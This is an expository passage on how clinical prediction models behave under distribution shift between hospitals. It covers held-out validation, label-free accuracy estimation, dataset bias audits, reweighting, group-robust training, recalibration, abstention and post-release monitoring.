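Most of the linear model's gain carries over to the held-out hospital, and so does most of the smaller gain from adding curves. Compared with the curved model, the network gains another 0.04 at the training hospitals but loses 0.01 at the held-out one, so the curved model is the better choice there.

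Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, this comparison reveals the ratio that no amount of testing at the training hospital could. The flexible model's advantage in squared error is E[g_s²] at the training hospital and 2E[g_s g_t] − E[g_s²] at the new one. Dividing the second by the first gives

share of the gain that survives = 2 × E[g_s g_t] / E[g_s²] − 1

The ratio is 0.75 if half the gain remains and 0.5 if none does, in which case the two models tie. A third hospital could have a different ratio, so the result from one held-out hospital is not conclusive.

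*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes how Takada and colleagues predicted heart failure from the records of 871,687 people at 225 English general practices. Their eight models differed in how many predictors they used, whether they included curves and interactions, and whether they were fitted with a penalty. Even the simplest model ranked patients well.

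Developers can overfit a held-out hospital too, by trying many models on it and keeping the best. Lin and colleagues therefore want researchers to finalize the linear and flexible models before anyone looks at the outcomes in the final test environment, and to report performance in the worst environment as well as the average. Repeating the test with several random seeds also helps for networks.

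### Estimating accuracy before outcomes are known

A hospital may have thousands of patient records but few confirmed outcomes. Researchers have developed ways to estimate a model's accuracy from the unlabelled records alone.

One method estimates accuracy on a new population using a confidence threshold. Suppose a model is right for 90% of 1,000 labelled patients from the training hospitals. The developers find the level that the model's confidence exceeds for 900 of those patients, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 for only 780 of 1,000 patients at the new hospital, the estimated accuracy there is 78%. This assumes that predictions made with a given confidence are as likely to be right at the new hospital as at the training hospitals.

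A second method is to run several models on the new records and count how often they disagree. When the models make different mistakes, more disagreement means more errors. But if they all rely on the same spurious cue, they can agree on wrong predictions.

Neither method can detect a pure concept shift. If two hospitals have identical inputs but different outcomes, any method that uses only the inputs gives both the same estimate.

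Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten of these methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the estimates and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. These are some of the results:

| Shifted test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
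|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from an unseen hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Blond men in CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods mostly worked on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had relied on, but were much less reliable on natural shifts. They did worst on groups that contradict a spurious cue. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence causes this. For example, a network that has learned to associate blond hair with women labels blond men as not blond with high confidence.

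Rank correlation shows whether a method for estimating accuracy on new data can pick the better of two models, but a hospital with one model needs to know whether an estimated accuracy of 78% is close to the true accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy alone predicts out-of-distribution accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2, so a high correlation there is little evidence that a method improves on that baseline.

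A more cautious approach looks for a worst case instead of a best guess. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, refine a method that trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The estimated limit on the new error rate is

old error + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data) + allowance for sampling error

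Suppose the model's error rate was 8% on the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old cases and 25% of new ones. With 10,000 cases from each population, the sampling allowance at 95% confidence is 2.7 points, so the error rate at the new hospital should be at most about 33%.

This limit holds only if the same rule gives the correct labels in both populations and is no further from the model's predictions than the critic is. Mishra and Liu found that the original critic disagreed with the model too much on cases that are common in both populations. Their version gives those cases less weight, and they report tighter limits that were still reliable on several real datasets.

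### Searching the data for spurious cues

Developers can also look for likely shortcuts before they train anything. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, introduce a procedure for this called G-AUDIT. For each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a scan, it computes two scores:

- Utility is the information the attribute A gives about the label Y, or H(Y) − H(Y | A), where H measures uncertainty. It is 0 if the attribute reveals nothing about the label and, after scaling, 1 if it determines the label.
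- Detectability measures how well a model can work out the attribute from the input data, such as the pixels of an image.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both. These are results for 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
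| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The image's original height has no medical meaning, but it can reveal which camera or clinic produced the photograph. A network could infer that height even after the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions.

A utility of 0.05 is small, about what a yes-or-no cue would score if it matched the label 63% of the time in a task with equally common classes. To measure the harm such a cue could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark of equal utility to the training images, then tested the model on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. The AUC fell by about 0.2, which is a worst case because a real cue is harder to detect and would rarely reverse completely.

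In an audit of intensive-care records used to predict deaths, several of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. The table records each missing value as an explicit entry, so logistic regression can use it as easily as a deep network can.

An earlier version of the procedure, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly invisible marks that researchers had planted in images. But an audit covers only the attributes someone recorded, and an expert still has to judge whether each one is a shortcut or a legitimate predictor, as age may be for cancer.

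### Reweighting the training data

If the only change is a covariate shift, developers can correct for it by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new population. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the distribution in the new population, and L(x) for a model's expected loss on patients with inputs x. Because P(y | x) is the same in both populations, L(x) is too, and the risk in the new population is

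R_Q = Σ Q(x) L(x) = Σ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × L(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each case multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 training patients are under 65 and 100 are older, while the new hospital has equal numbers of each. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the younger patients and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the older ones. Both groups then count for 500. The price is a noisier estimate, because half of it now rests on 100 people. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

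(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

With only ten older patients, each would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40. If the sample had no older patients, there would be none to reweight. Weighting also fails if the relation between inputs and outcome changes, because it makes the model fit the old relation more closely for the kinds of patient given the most weight.

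When x is a full set of measurements, nobody knows P(x) or Q(x), but developers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. With equal numbers of each, the weight for a record is the classifier's odds that it is new. If the classifier is almost never wrong, the two populations hardly overlap and the weights are useless. That would be a problem for chest X-rays, since Zech and colleagues found that a network can identify the hospital almost perfectly.

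Weighting often helps linear models more than flexible ones. When the true relationship is curved, a linear model needs the weights to best fit the new population, even with unlimited data. If a flexible model has already learned the whole curve, weighting would only make its estimates noisier. Weighting may also have little or no effect on a large model that fits every training example, as Sagawa and colleagues showed.

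### Training for the worst group, or for what stays the same

Group-robust training, often called group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Suppose a rare group makes up a tenth of the data. One model is wrong for 5% of the common group and 30% of the rare group, and another is wrong for 12% and 15%. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average error is lower, at 7.5% against 12.3%, whereas group-robust training selects the second because its worst-group error is 15% rather than 30%.

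Invariance methods look for relationships that are the same in every training environment. In the earlier two-feature example, the spurious feature x₂ agreed with the label 90% of the time, and least squares gave weights of 0.26 to the core feature and 0.59 to the spurious one. At a second hospital with 70% agreement, the best weights would be 0.46 and 0.22. A model that uses only the core feature has the same best weight, 0.5, at both hospitals. One such method, invariant risk minimisation, penalises features whose best weights differ between environments, so it would favour the core feature. If x₂ agreed with the label 90% of the time at both hospitals, the best weights would be the same at both, and the penalty could not identify x₂ as spurious.

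These methods have been disappointing in large comparisons. In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found that they narrowed the shift gap by lowering ID accuracy, without raising OOD accuracy. Techniques meant for label shift often lowered both. The researchers chose every method's settings by ID accuracy, which may have worsened some methods' results, but a developer with no data from the new population would have to choose settings in much the same way.

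More recent work does little to change that view. Yu and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that no such method has significantly improved on ordinary training. But in their own tests on four styles of picture, four such methods made a model's accuracy slightly easier to estimate without labels, raising the average rank correlation from 0.55 to between 0.57 and 0.62.

The remedies that worked on Waterbirds and CelebA addressed an easier problem, because researchers knew the misleading cue, had examples that contradicted it, and tested on the same groups that appeared in training. A new hospital may differ in ways not represented in any training group. Developers who start from a pretrained network can also fit a linear probe before fine-tuning to protect the network's features.

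### Adjusting probabilities with local data

de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data*, note that the links between predictors and outcomes often differ between settings, so models need local revision. The simplest revision is recalibration, which leaves the model alone and adjusts its output:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

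The intercept a raises or lowers every risk, and the slope b spreads the risks out or pulls them together. Under pure label shift, b is 1 and only a has to change. In the earlier example, where the pneumonia rate falls from Mount Sinai's level to NIH's, a would be about −3.8. Recalibration works the same way for a deep network and for logistic regression. If b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of patients by risk, so it can't improve a poor AUC.

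*Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* shows why a model's intercept may need adjusting for each hospital. When researchers held out each hospital in turn, the AUC averaged 0.82 and the calibration slope 0.95, and neither varied between hospitals by more than chance would explain. The average level of risk did vary, and chance would not explain 83% of that variation. Most of the variation came from one hospital with few patients, so it may not reflect a real difference.

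Recalibration is also imprecise when the local sample is small. If 5% of patients in a sample of 200 have the outcome, the local rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. With a sample of 2,000, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

### When a model should decline to answer

A model can also abstain, which means passing difficult cases to a clinician. Suppose it is right for 95% of the 800 patients it is most confident about and 60% of the other 200. Its accuracy is 88% if it handles all 1,000 patients and 95% if it abstains on the 200, but abstaining gives staff more work.

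This depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which is less likely after a shift. Stacey and colleagues trained probes to pick out doubtful answers from language models, but the probes lost about half their score or more on new datasets and tasks. The blond men in CelebA are a harder case, because a network that is confidently wrong about them would not pass them on.

Another option is to withhold predictions for inputs that are unlike the training data, whatever the model's confidence. For polygenic scores, the limit could be based on genetic distance from the training data, since Ding and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew. A distance limit would not catch patients who resemble the training data but whose outcomes are related to their features in a different way. A strict limit would also exclude many of the people already underrepresented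 in the training data.

### After release

Testing a predictor before release can't account for changes that happen afterward. The COVID-19 network that Shenouda and colleagues studied did worse on a set of X-rays that came from the same institution but extended to a later date.

When outcomes take months to arrive, Lin and colleagues suggest watching in the meantime for changes in the range of the inputs, discrepancies in predicted probabilities and changes in the estimated effects of variables. They stress that this monitoring can't replace a check against final outcomes. Some changes in the inputs are harmless, and a concept shift may not affect the inputs at all.

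Checking a model against outcomes requires enough cases. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy over 100 patients will often be anywhere from 84% to 96%, so a result of 85% is weak evidence of a decline. Over 1,000 patients the range is about 88% to 92%, so 85% would be strong evidence of one.

Regulators have asked for some of these checks. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. The principles call for test data that are independent of the training data, and name the collection site as one possible source of dependence. They also call for testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release. The principles aren't binding, and they don't require each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using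 it.
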